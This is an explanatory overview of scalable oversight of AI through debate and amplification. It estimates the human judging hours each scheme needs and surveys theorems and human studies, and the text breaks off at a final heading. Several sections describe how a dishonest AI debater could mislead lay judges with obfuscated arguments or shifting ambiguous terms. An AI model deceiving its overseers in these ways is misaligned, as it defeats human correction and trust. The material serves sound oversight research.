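# The human time needed for lay oversight of AI, and who could supply it

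## Lay judges, debate, amplification and the arithmetic of judging time

Human oversight of AI means that people check what AI systems produce or do, and correct it when it is wrong. Much of AI training already depends on people who compare two answers or rate an action, and developers use their ratings to adjust the system. This works as long as those people can tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that outperform their supervisors. Debate and amplification are two proposed solutions. In both, AI systems help reduce a hard question to something a person can judge, so both need human judgments, which take time.

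The human time needed for lay oversight depends on how many decisions people review, how many questions each decision raises, how many people answer each question, and how long each answer takes. One possible source of that time is the general public, sitting in citizens' assemblies or in small juries drawn by lot.

### Why people may be unable to check AI work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, uses the example of a person trying to judge a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The person can see the whole move and may know all the rules, but how good the move is depends on what follows from it many turns later.

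Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell listed more everyday obstacles in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). People have biases. They also lack knowledge. For example, whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice can depend on both medicine and law. Some questions, such as how to design the best transit system, take more working out than a person can manage in the time available. In such cases a person may fail to recognise a right answer even if one exists.

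*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) ranks tasks by how much a person can contribute. A person can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot do others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can judge the result on sight. In a third group of tasks, the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find, even with an explanation. Debate and amplification are meant for this third group.

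The volume of AI output is a separate difficulty. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue that it could overwhelm human reviewers long before the output is beyond expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code. Competent engineers could follow most of that code if they had enough time.

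### Debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set debate up as a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave more true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and training pushes both systems towards whatever wins.

Their example is where to go on vacation. One system answers Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans that way. The first system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer to that, Bali wins. The judge can decide by following this one line of argument to its end, without knowing about passport processing beforehand or listing everything for and against the two places.

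That is also why a debate can be short. The full case for an answer is a branching tree of points, objections and replies, too large to show anyone. A debate follows a single path through the tree. If both debaters are strong, each makes the best move available at every step, so the outcome of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go can tell which of two professionals is probably better by watching one game and counting the score.

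All of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical claim. If judges fall for well-told lies, training will reward debaters for telling them. Irving and Askell suspected that debate magnifies the strengths of judges above some level of ability and the weaknesses of judges below it, though they called this only an intuition. Researchers are now testing debate with ordinary people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected decisions from 507 people who were not experts in the topics at issue.

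### Amplification

Amplification starts from a person who cannot answer a whole question but can identify its parts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a large computer network. No one can manage every detail of the network's security, but a person can split the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those attacks might interact. AI assistants take on these parts. The smallest tasks, such as deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious, are simple enough for a person to do unaided.

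Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turn this into a training loop:

1. A person receives a question and poses a subquestion that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current AI system answers the subquestion, and the person poses another, for a fixed number of rounds.
3. The person combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question.
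4. The developers train the AI system to give that combined answer directly, and use the improved system as the assistant from then on.

Early in training the assistant's answers are useless, so the person in effect works alone. Later the person mostly coordinates. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits questions and combines the answers, with no outside measure. The scheme therefore depends on people splitting questions well. Someone who forgot to ask how attacks on servers and routers interact could approve a flawed defence because the plan for each looked sound separately.

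A debate judge makes one decision, after an exchange that may take a while to read, while a person using amplification makes a series of smaller ones about what to ask, what to ask next and how to combine the replies. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol of this kind in production.

### Judges, judgments and lotteries

A lay judge is a person without special expertise in the subject who decides which AI answer or action is acceptable. A judgment is one person's answer to one question, including, in amplification, questions like "what should we ask first?" A verdict is the decision reached by combining all the judges' judgments on one question. If three lay judges read the vacation debate and two pick Bali, they have made three judgments and reached one verdict.

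The unit of time is the judgment-hour, which is one hour of one person's time spent judging. Three people who each spend twenty minutes on a case use one judgment-hour, whether they discuss it or read it alone.

Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already accepts its conclusion, and suggested that a majority vote of several randomly chosen judges might do better than one judge. They also pointed to courts, where experts explain technical details to jurors with no background in them.

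Choosing people by lottery is called sortition. Organisers usually balance the draw so that the group matches the population on traits such as age and sex. *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Chwalisz's study for the OECD, describes this combination as common to all the cases it covers. As Irving and Askell point out, asking people which of two answers is better mixes facts with values, so the choice of judges shapes what the AI system learns to count as good, and a lottery means the developer does not make that choice.

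Spada and Peixoto (2025), in *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, define a mini-public as a group chosen at random that learns about an issue, discusses it and reaches a public judgment with recommendations. A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public, typically of 50 to 200 people who meet over several days or weekends. Most mini-publics are smaller, and Spada and Peixoto report a median of 40 participants in the OECD's database. They doubt that such groups can represent a population. If 60% of the public favoured a policy, support in random groups of 40 could range from 45% to 75% before discussion began.

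A jury here is a small panel drawn by lot that decides one or a few narrow questions and then disbands. It differs from the "citizens' juries" in the literature on mini-publics, which deliberate on a policy topic and write recommendations. The jury's task would be closer to the vacation example, in that its members would read the exchange and pick the winner.

### Judging for training and judging in deployment

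People can judge an AI system's work while developers are still training it, so that their judgments shape how it behaves, or once it is in use, when they can let a particular answer or action through or stop it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) make this distinction in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. They write that much research on scalable oversight uses human judgment to produce training signals. Once a system is in use, the typical overseer is a single person who must accept or reject one model's answer.

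Training needs a limited number of judgments, and the judges can stop once the system has learned from them. Debate began as a training method of this kind. Irving and colleagues call alignment, the task of making an AI system act as people want, a training-time problem because the behaviour of a trained system is hard to repair. In their design, the trained system gives its opening answer without a debate or a judge. They also expected human time to run short during training, so they proposed teaching a second model to predict human verdicts and decide most debates. Developers can also replace human judges entirely, as *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) does with an AI judge.

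Review in deployment must continue for as long as the system runs, because decisions keep arriving. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards on the same coding agent, one that passes five actions a day to a human reviewer and one that passes five hundred. All five hundred draw on the same limited pool of attention, and the next day brings five hundred more. A fixed set of judgments can wait a month if judges are scarce, but when decisions keep arriving faster than judges can review them, the backlog grows until someone must either hold up the AI system or approve its actions without proper review. For sufficiently powerful systems running at machine scale and speed, Shah and colleagues would supplement human overseers with automated monitoring. A monitor that costs little to run would check everything and pass the most suspicious or unclear cases to more capable and expensive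 monitors.

In practice, training doesn't always need just a fixed stock of human time. Christiano and colleagues train a model to imitate the person who splits the questions, and find that they must keep updating it because the assistant whose answers it sees keeps changing. People therefore have to add to the stock throughout training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes an AI company that keeps training its system during internal use, which would turn the stock into a continuing flow.

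### The formula for judging hours

The hours a scheme needs are a product:

H = N × f × q × k × t × (1 + o)

| Symbol | Meaning | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| N | decisions the AI system makes | 1,000 |
| f | share of decisions that people review | 10% |
| q | human questions per reviewed decision | 2 |
| k | judges per question | 3 |
| t | hours per judgment | 1/6 (10 minutes) |
| o | overhead for training, breaks and replacement of judges, as a fraction of judging time | 0 |
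| H | hours needed | 100 |

In the example, people review 100 of the 1,000 decisions. These decisions raise 200 questions, and each question needs one verdict. Three judges consider each question, which makes 600 judgments. At ten minutes each, the judgments take 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours. If training and breaks added 50% more time, o would be 0.5 and the total would be 150 hours.

Because the factors multiply, changing any one of them changes the total in proportion. Reviewing every decision instead of a tenth would raise the total from 100 hours to 1,000, while using one judge per question instead of three would lower it from 100 to about 33. The same formula applies to training, where N is a total and H is the hours needed once, and to deployment, where N is a rate. In the example, 1,000 decisions a day would require 100 judging hours every day, or twenty people judging for five hours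 each.

The time t in the formula has to be an average over judgments, not over decisions, because hard decisions can raise more questions that each take longer to answer. Suppose that of the 100 reviewed decisions, 90 are easy and raise one five-minute question each, while ten are hard and raise eleven half-hour questions each. The average is two questions per decision. A planner who averaged the minutes over decisions would put t at seven and a half minutes and budget 75 hours. The true figure is 187.5 hours, because most of the questions come from the hard cases. The difference matters most where a filter picks out the difficult cases for people to see, as in the scheme of Shah and colleagues.

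H measures labour, not delay or quality. Three judges working at the same time for ten minutes use half a judgment-hour but delay the decision by only ten minutes. An hour from a bored or exhausted judge counts the same as any other.

For years, research on debate paid more attention to what the method could decide than to how much human effort it would need. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) criticizes earlier theory for this and presents theorems on how little of a debate a judge needs to inspect.

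### An early guess at the scale

The best-known early estimate of the human effort comes from Irving and Askell. They wrote that they "cannot rule out" needing thousands to tens of thousands of people to train an artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Together, these people would supply millions to tens of millions of short interactions, such as answering questions and judging debates.

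Nobody knew how many samples of human judgment it would take to align such a system. Developers could replace some of them with knowledge that the system picks up from books and the internet, but Irving and Askell thought a fairly large number would probably still have to come from people. More samples also reduce noise, which improves safety, so someone unsure of the number needed should plan for many. When judges make independent random mistakes, averaging four times as many judgments halves the random error, but it doesn't reduce mistakes that all the judges share.

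Irving and Askell's figures are order-of-magnitude guesses. They had no measurements to base them on, and each range spans a factor of ten or more. AI systems could not yet debate in ordinary language when they wrote, so their paper proposes experiments with human debaters instead. The estimate also covers only training, not any ongoing review a deployed system would need.

Even so, the two ranges together suggest that they imagined people who would judge many times, unlike a juror who decides one case. A million interactions divided among a thousand people, or ten million among ten thousand, is about a thousand each. Repeated judging also fits their other suggestions, which include training people to judge better, having peers assess each other's reasoning, and giving the better judges more weight or a supervisory role.

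## How many human judgments a debate needs

In the formula for judging hours, q is the number of questions humans must answer for each reviewed decision. For debate, q equals one when the debaters can find any flaw in each other's arguments, because the judges only have to decide who won. When the debaters can't, one decision may take thousands of human checks or more. The number depends mainly on how many mistakes an argument can contain before its conclusion changes.

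### Cross-examination

The design that asks least of the judge is cross-examination. Theorists usually call the two AI debaters Alice and Bob. Suppose the dispute comes down to a long calculation with a yes-or-no result:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step, ending with the answer.
2. Bob either accepts all of it or points to one step that does not follow from the steps feeding into it.
3. The judge checks that step alone. If it is wrong, Bob wins. If it is right, Alice wins.

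If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and a capable Bob will find it. Bob has no error to show the judge if every step is right. The judge reads only a few of Alice's lines, even if she writes a million.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this reading by debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no symbols) that a judge must read to decide the debate correctly, whatever the dishonest debater tries. The measure counts bits read from the transcript or the original question, not the full length of the transcript.

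They treat the calculation as a circuit, a network of simple gates that each turn two bits into one. The judge first reads Bob's pointer. Naming one gate among a million takes about 20 bits, because 2 multiplied by itself 20 times is roughly a million. The judge then reads the value Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs, which adds three bits. In general:

bits read ≤ log₂(size of the calculation) + 3

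Judging a calculation of about a million steps therefore requires reading at most 23 bits. Judging one a thousand times longer, with about a billion steps, requires reading at most 33.

If each of the n bits in the question could affect the answer, the judge must read at least about log₂ n bits. Each bit the judge reads can send them to one of two places next, so a judge who reads 10 bits can reach only about a thousand places. Any part of the question outside those places could change without the judge noticing. Letting the judge pick places at random and be wrong up to a third of the time lowers this minimum by only about three bits.

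The paper's main theorem is that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can settle exactly the problems in a class called PSPACE/poly. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The "/poly" means the computer also gets a modest amount of extra information for each length of question. Irving, Christiano and Amodei had already shown in 2018 that debates of reasonable length with an efficient judge can settle everything in PSPACE. The new result means that such debates can settle all the same problems with the judge reading very little. In the proof, Alice also writes out the judge's own reasoning, so that Bob can point to a mistake in it.

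"Proportional" allows for a multiplier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a question of a million bits needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is, but 20 is close to the minimum. If the calculation needed a million cubed steps, their formula would allow up to 63 queries, which is still very little to read.

### Why 23 bits are not 23 questions, or a few seconds

The 23 bits make up one question for a human to answer. Twenty of them only specify where to look, as a page and line number would. So a debate with cross-examination needs one human judgment (q = 1), and the human time required depends mostly on t, the time per judgment.

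The theorem gives no figure for t. Checking whether a gate combined two bits correctly takes no thought, but the last step of a debate in ordinary language is a claim about the world, and the judge may need to know the earlier arguments to understand it. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes 2019 experiments in which people played the debaters and argued about physics puzzles. Under the rules, the judge was to decide one narrow claim from the final round, but also to read the earlier rounds if the claim made no sense without them.

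Short claims also made ambiguity easier to exploit. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or the ice and the air. A dishonest debater could switch between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument the honest debater attacked, and the honest debater had only 250 characters to explain the switch. The researchers therefore let a debater question an earlier copy of the opponent, one that had not seen the rest of the debate, and show the judge any inconsistent answers. They called this cross-examination, which is where the term comes from. The questioning happens away from the judge, so it takes none of the judge's time unless a debater quotes from it.

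The target was for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes. In earlier, free-form debates, even very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour did not decide reliably. A dispute that is tiny by the theorem's measure can still take a person an hour to judge.

The theorem also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one always finds the best reply, that the judge is a machine that never misreads a step, and that everyone knows in advance how the calculation is laid out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the amount of reading would grow as slowly in debates between real language models, what happens when debaters have limited computing power, and how many extra questions are needed when some steps depend on human values.

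### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies tasks in which some steps require human judgment. It models that judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than the task itself, while the judge needs far less.

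One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The review must leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw, and people have to judge what counts as clear. Alice carries out the whole review and predicts how a person would judge each study. Bob can dispute one of these predictions, and the judge asks a real person only if he does. If people always give the same answer to the same question, the protocol needs at most one human answer, however many studies the review covers.

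The saving comes from the fact that only the judge's queries require human time. The debaters also consult "human judgment" constantly, but they predict it from what they learned in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also plan to use people only during training. Once the system is in use, the debate still runs, and users trust Alice's output unless Bob objects.

People do not always give the same answer, so the paper has a second protocol. Alice states the probability that a person would give a certain answer, for example a 75% chance that they would call a study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts the question to human raters and compares Alice's figure with the share who call the study flawed. The human time is fixed in the sense that the number of raters does not depend on the length of the task.

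The number of answers is fixed, but it is large. The protocol as printed calls for 192 × 150² × ln 100 answers, or about 20 million, to a single disputed question. Even this assumes a favourable case, in which a small shift in people's answers can shift the final result by no more than the same amount. If the result could shift ten times as much, the number would be a hundred times larger. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and the computer-checked version uses different ones, so 20 million is a poor guide to what a real scheme would need. But some of the difficulty would remain under any constants, because the judge has to tell whether Alice's figure is off by a sixth of a percentage point. If the true share is three quarters, a poll with a standard error of that size takes about 67,500 people. In the formula, q stays at one and k, the number of judges per question, becomes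 very large.

Alice must also write out the full argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this can be impossible in practice. An AI system may reach an answer quickly through shortcuts it learned from a huge body of training data. If it takes a thousand such steps, and each needs a million more to justify to a lay person, the written argument has a billion steps. The AI systems would have to produce and search all of them, even though people would read almost none.

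### Obfuscated arguments

The natural way around this is to write out only the disputed parts, as in the vacation debate. Alice breaks a claim into a few sub-claims, Bob attacks one, and they repeat this until a person can judge what is left. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a piece of software. Bob says a certain function returns the wrong value. Alice traces the function, Bob disputes one call to a library, Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version. A person can check which version is running without understanding the rest of the code.

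All of this depends on Bob knowing which part of the argument to challenge. Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making what they call an obfuscated argument. Such an argument contains a fatal error, and both debaters know that its conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the error is.

Their simplest illustration uses a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but no one knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above X. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. Whichever one they challenge, the dishonest debater splits it again in the same way. At the end, the judge examines one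 small range of numbers, almost certainly finds no factor, and sides with the dishonest debater.

Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to fool anyone, since an honest debater could explain that finding factors is far harder than testing for them. They worried more about their physics debates, where, as far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every question they had been studying. The debater would keep adding relevant-sounding sub-claims, each with about an even chance of being true if the overall answer was wrong. After enough rounds, the debater would either be defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to prove anything.

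Honest arguments looked much like dishonest ones to the judge. Two honest arguments had around 30 parts each with less than half of the argument laid out, and one wrong part could make the whole argument fail. The debaters' largest disagreement about the smallest claims was between 96% and nearly 100% confidence. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

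An obfuscated argument undoes the saving in human time. If one of a thousand final claims is false and nobody knows which, checking one at random has a one in a thousand chance of finding it. To be sure of finding it, someone has to check all thousand. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if random checks would find its flaws. This requires the argument to be either small or robust, meaning that many parts would have to be wrong before the conclusion failed.

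### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 protocol addresses this problem by no longer requiring Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, still breaks the claim into sub-claims, but Bob, the estimator, only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim where Bob's estimate seems wrong and says whether the estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that sub-claim, and a person judges only the last round.

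Suppose one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a one-in-ten chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and most likely picks a true one, for which Bob's estimate is off by only a tenth. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains very little by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always produce estimates good enough for this with computing power comparable to Alice's. In the proof, however, Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of sub-claims, so each step can have only a few.

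The drawback is that some true claims lose, because Bob can defeat a long chain of reasoning by giving every step a slightly low probability. To win with a true claim, Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its parts shift a little. If every available argument is unstable, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true, which the authors regard as erring on the side of safety. For mathematical proofs, where every step matters, they suggest having a computer check the proof instead.

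The number of debates also depends on stability. If each claim splits into w sub-claims, down to a depth of d levels, a simple recursive debate needs about w^d debates before Bob catches a single flaw. Prover-estimator debate needs about ρ^d debates to give a useful training signal, where ρ measures how unstable the argument is and can be much smaller than w. The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so the judge can still get an individual question wrong.

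### How sensitive the conclusion is to errors

An early version of that paper had an error in its main theorem. Three researchers found and fixed it, then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI system that has done a piece of social science. One of its claims is that a certain statistical assumption is justified, and everyone agrees to accept this if most published papers on the matter are sound and support it.

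Suppose the overall claim is that most of the papers support a conclusion, and Alice lists two thirds of them as supportive. If the claim is false, the true share is at most a half, so Alice must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob doesn't need to know which ones, because if he picks at random from the papers Alice listed as supportive, each pick has at least a one in four chance (1/6 divided by 2/3) of hitting a misreported one. A few picks will probably expose the lie.

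Now suppose Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim. One misreported paper is enough to overturn the majority, and if Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. To be certain, he would have to check all 50. The new protocol doesn't require this. Alice loses immediately if Bob can show that her conclusion is too sensitive to single errors, even if all 50 papers are exactly as she described. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable where each part of the argument rests on fuzzy human judgment.

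The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ, which is provably the same as stability in the earlier protocol. To compute it, Bob gives each sub-claim a weight of zero or more, so that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is ρ.

With 66 of 99 papers in support, it takes 17 errors to lose the majority. Bob can give each supporting paper a weight of 1/17, and the sum of the weights, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.9. If exactly two thirds of the papers are in support and the threshold is exactly half, ρ is 4. With 50 of 99 in support, one error is enough to lose the majority, so each supporting paper needs a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. For a proof with 99 steps that must all be right, ρ is 99. Bob then picks a sub-claim at random in proportion to the weights. If Alice's claim is false,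 he picks a false sub-claim with probability at least 1/ρ.

Each sub-claim may itself need breaking down. For example, a paper is sound only if its data, methods and reasoning are, and each of these may rest on further evidence. If a claim is false, a random pick from its sub-claims has at least a 1/ρ chance of being false too. So when the top claim is a lie, Bob reaches a false final claim after d levels at least once in every ρ^d runs on average. The alternative is to check all w^d final claims.

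| Structure of the argument at every level | 1 level | 3 levels | 5 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds support (ρ = 4) | 4 | 64 | 1,024 |
| 50 of 99 support (ρ = 50) | 50 | 125,000 | 312.5 million |
| Checking all 99 sub-claims | 99 | 970,299 | about 9.5 billion |

The first two rows give the average number of runs needed to catch a lie in the worst case. With five levels and ρ = 4, that average is 1,024, but Bob needs about 4,700 runs to have a 99% chance of catching the lie.

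Li and colleagues improve on prover-estimator debate in two ways. Their guarantee covers every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In the earlier protocol, Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways, which would make training harder.

They also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Any checker that is right with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim being debated is true or false, needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d queries to human judgment. For five levels, ρ = 4 and a 10% chance of error, that is about 819. The bound assumes that the final claims are all different and that human judgment is a black box, which the checker can query but not inspect. Getting around the bound would require knowing something about how people judge beyond the answers they give. The authors doubt that the classical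 methods for this, which amount to reading the judge's code, could work on people.

### Who makes the repeated checks

The human time required depends greatly on whether people or AI systems carry out the 1,024 runs. Li and colleagues describe ρ^d as computing time used by the debaters. But in the protocol as written, each run that reaches the bottom ends with a human judge ruling on the final claim. Taken literally, 1,024 runs mean 1,024 questions for human judges. At ten minutes per question, with one judge on each, a single decision would take 171 hours of human time, compared with ten minutes under cross-examination.

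The accounting from doubly-efficient debate suggests a way to use fewer human judgments. Bob could follow all 1,024 paths with Alice alone, predict how a person would rule at the end of each, and take to a real person only a claim that Alice seems to have got wrong. That would bring q back to one. Li and colleagues come close to this when they write that their protocol lets Bob find a flawed sub-claim for the human judge. They also mention that doubly-efficient debate could reduce the human queries to one, although its debaters would have to work through the entire tree of 9.5 billion claims. They do not spell out the combination, and their lower bound does not settle whether it would work, because it treats Bob and the judge as a single checker and counts their queries together.

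So for this kind of debate, q lies between one and a few times ρ^d, depending on how far the developers trust an AI system to predict people's answers to small questions. Trusting it is risky because a false claim reaches a person only if Bob predicts that the person will reject it. If Alice and Bob have learned the same mistaken beliefs about human judgment, Bob will pass over the claim and no person will see it.

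Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to relying on a second debater. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and they doubt that either assumption is realistic. They instead use a single AI system that has to prove its answer to the judge, with random checks on the human judgments it relied on. If the result would still hold with a share ε of those judgments wrong, the number of human checks is on the order of 1/ε. For a result that would hold with 1% of the judgments wrong, that is about a hundred checks, times a constant. Their most efficient version also assumes that the AI system cannot break certain kinds of cryptography, and all versions need a full description of the calculation at the start.

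Without Bob, fragile conclusions still take more human judgments to check. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. In the formula for judging hours, this means fewer questions for people to check but more judges for each.

### A judge who never tires, learns or leaves

All of these results count questions put to an oracle that answers anything in one step and has no memory. In most of them, the oracle is always right. In the version where its answers vary, each is an independent draw with the same odds, so the millionth is as reliable as the first. In 2023, Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open what happens when the judge is wrong about some subset of questions. Their prover-estimator paper two years later still listed systematic human error as a problem for future protocols.

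The 1,024 checks show how much this leaves out. A person working through them in a dishonest debate could find 1,023 true claims and one false one. By the time they reached the false one, they might be approving claims out of habit. They might also have learned a good deal about the subject and become quicker or more accurate, which the theory doesn't account for. Or they might have left after the first two hundred checks, and a replacement would have to read enough of the earlier rounds to understand the next claim. The formula for judging hours counts that reading time as overhead, but the theorems leave it out.

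## How many human judgments amplification needs

A debate can settle a question by following one line of argument to its end, but in amplification a person splits the question into parts and needs an answer to each. If people had to answer those parts, and the parts of those parts, the work would multiply with each level. Iterated amplification, the training loop that Christiano and colleagues proposed in 2018, avoids this by having people split only a sample of questions, one level at a time.

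### The cost of a full tree

If each question splits into b sub-questions, and the splitting continues for d levels, the lowest level holds b^d questions. With five sub-questions per question and six levels, that is 15,625 questions, enough to give 15,625 people one each. A seventh level would raise the number to 78,125.

Each of the 3,906 questions above the lowest level requires six judgments, five to choose its sub-questions and one to combine their answers. Answering one question with the whole tree therefore takes 39,061 judgments, or about 6,500 hours at ten minutes each.

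Splitting a question can add time even when it has only two parts. Su, Cardie and Healey (2025), in *Multi-Hop Question Answering*, timed 40 crowd workers on questions that require combining several facts, such as where the 40th US president was born. Given the relevant paragraphs, workers took 97 seconds on average to answer such a question directly. Splitting one took 20 seconds, answering a single sub-question took 139, and combining the answers took 9. Doing all of this for a two-part question would take a person about five minutes, three times as long as answering directly. If a model answered the two sub-questions, the person would spend only 29 seconds.

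### How iterated amplification avoids the tree

Iterated amplification relies on that division of labour, so a question with k sub-questions needs only k + 1 human judgments. With five sub-questions, that is six judgments (q = 6), however many levels a full tree would have.

The depth comes from distillation, in which the developers train the model to give the combined answer directly. Once the model can answer questions that need one level of splitting, it can help a person with questions that need two, and so on. Christiano and colleagues describe the final model as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of the person.

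Six judgments per question would still be too many if training required millions of questions. So people split only a sample of the questions, and a second model that imitates them handles the rest. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) also notes that a human doesn't have to carry out the step every time.

Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy tasks. In one, each of 64 items points to another, and the system has to work out which item you reach after following, say, 40 pointers from a given start. That question can be split into where you are after 20 pointers and where 20 more would take you from there. Systems trained directly on correct answers needed tens of millions of examples to learn such tasks. Systems trained by amplification learned them almost as quickly, with only 6,000 to 24,000 requests for help with splitting questions, depending on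 the task. If ten million training questions required 24,000 human judgments, people would supply about one judgment per 400 questions.

No people took part in these experiments, though. A short program split the questions, and the authors expected realistic tasks to need far more examples. The results suggest that learning to split questions can take far fewer examples than learning to answer them, but they give little indication of how many hours people would need.

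### The human work that remains

People still have to demonstrate how to split questions and combine answers, and a model trained to imitate them could learn their mistakes. In the study by Su and colleagues, workers combined answers correctly 97% of the time but split questions correctly only 78% of the time. Their most common mistake was to leave out the question that brings the facts together, such as which of two dates is earlier.

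People also have to keep supplying new demonstrations as the questions get harder. In the toy experiments, the questions got harder each time the model reached 85% accuracy, and its accuracy then fell.

Finally, someone has to check the results. *An overview of 11 proposals* describes combining amplification with intermittent oversight, in which a person, helped by the current model, inspects the model in training whenever it changes. These inspections add to the human time unless a model also replaces the person in them.

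### Factored cognition

Before language models were good enough to act as assistants, researchers tested amplification with people in every role. Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do complex thinking in small pieces, each handled by someone who sees little of the rest. The research organisation Ought built several tools to test this hypothesis. One was Relay, a web app where participants took turns improving a shared workspace, each with a strict time limit such as ten minutes (Ought, 2018).

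Some work fits into such short turns. *solving math problems by relay* mentions a problem about prime numbers that required a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could program this test in ten minutes without understanding the whole problem.

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had people judge claims about film reviews they had not read. An expert who had read the review made a claim about it and supported the claim with sub-claims and short quotes. A second expert added quotes against each step. Each judge then saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. If any step looked weak, the claim counted as false.

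The analysis covers 49 claims and 2,722 judgments:

| What judges saw | Judgments per claim | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 17 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 7 | 65% |
| The claim, sub-claims and quotes, one step at a time | 32 | 69% |

Ought chose the cutoffs for a weak step after seeing the data, and other cutoffs gave figures from 55% to 67%. Ought could not tell whether adding sub-claims made a real difference, even though this took more than four times as many judgments as quotes alone. The judges disagreed widely about the same step, so each step needed several judges.

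### Summarising books

The largest test with human workers was OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), in which Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model, to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised the passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. Workers wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and saw only the text for the step they were working on.

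Workers took over 12 hours on average to read a whole book and another hour to write a summary, more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks took. The project used about 100,000 human labels, which were written summaries and comparisons. If each label took between 1.8 minutes (a quick comparison) and 15 minutes (a slow summary), the total was between 3,000 and 25,000 hours. The researchers estimated that workers reading whole books could have covered at most 2,000 in the same time.

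The saving depends on the model writing most of the summaries. A book needs about 220 of them. At six and a half minutes each, people would take about 24 hours to write them all, nearly twice as long as one person would take to read and summarise the book.

People also didn't have to work on every part of the tree. Wu and colleagues found that a model trained only on the opening passages of books and the first summary combining them did about as well on whole books as one trained on all levels of the tree.

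Checking the final summaries took nearly 1,000 hours of reading, because the people judging them had to know the books. Two workers read each of 40 new books, including novels. They gave just over 5% of the best model's summaries six out of seven, a score that some human summaries also received. On average, the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people.

### Letting the model do the splitting

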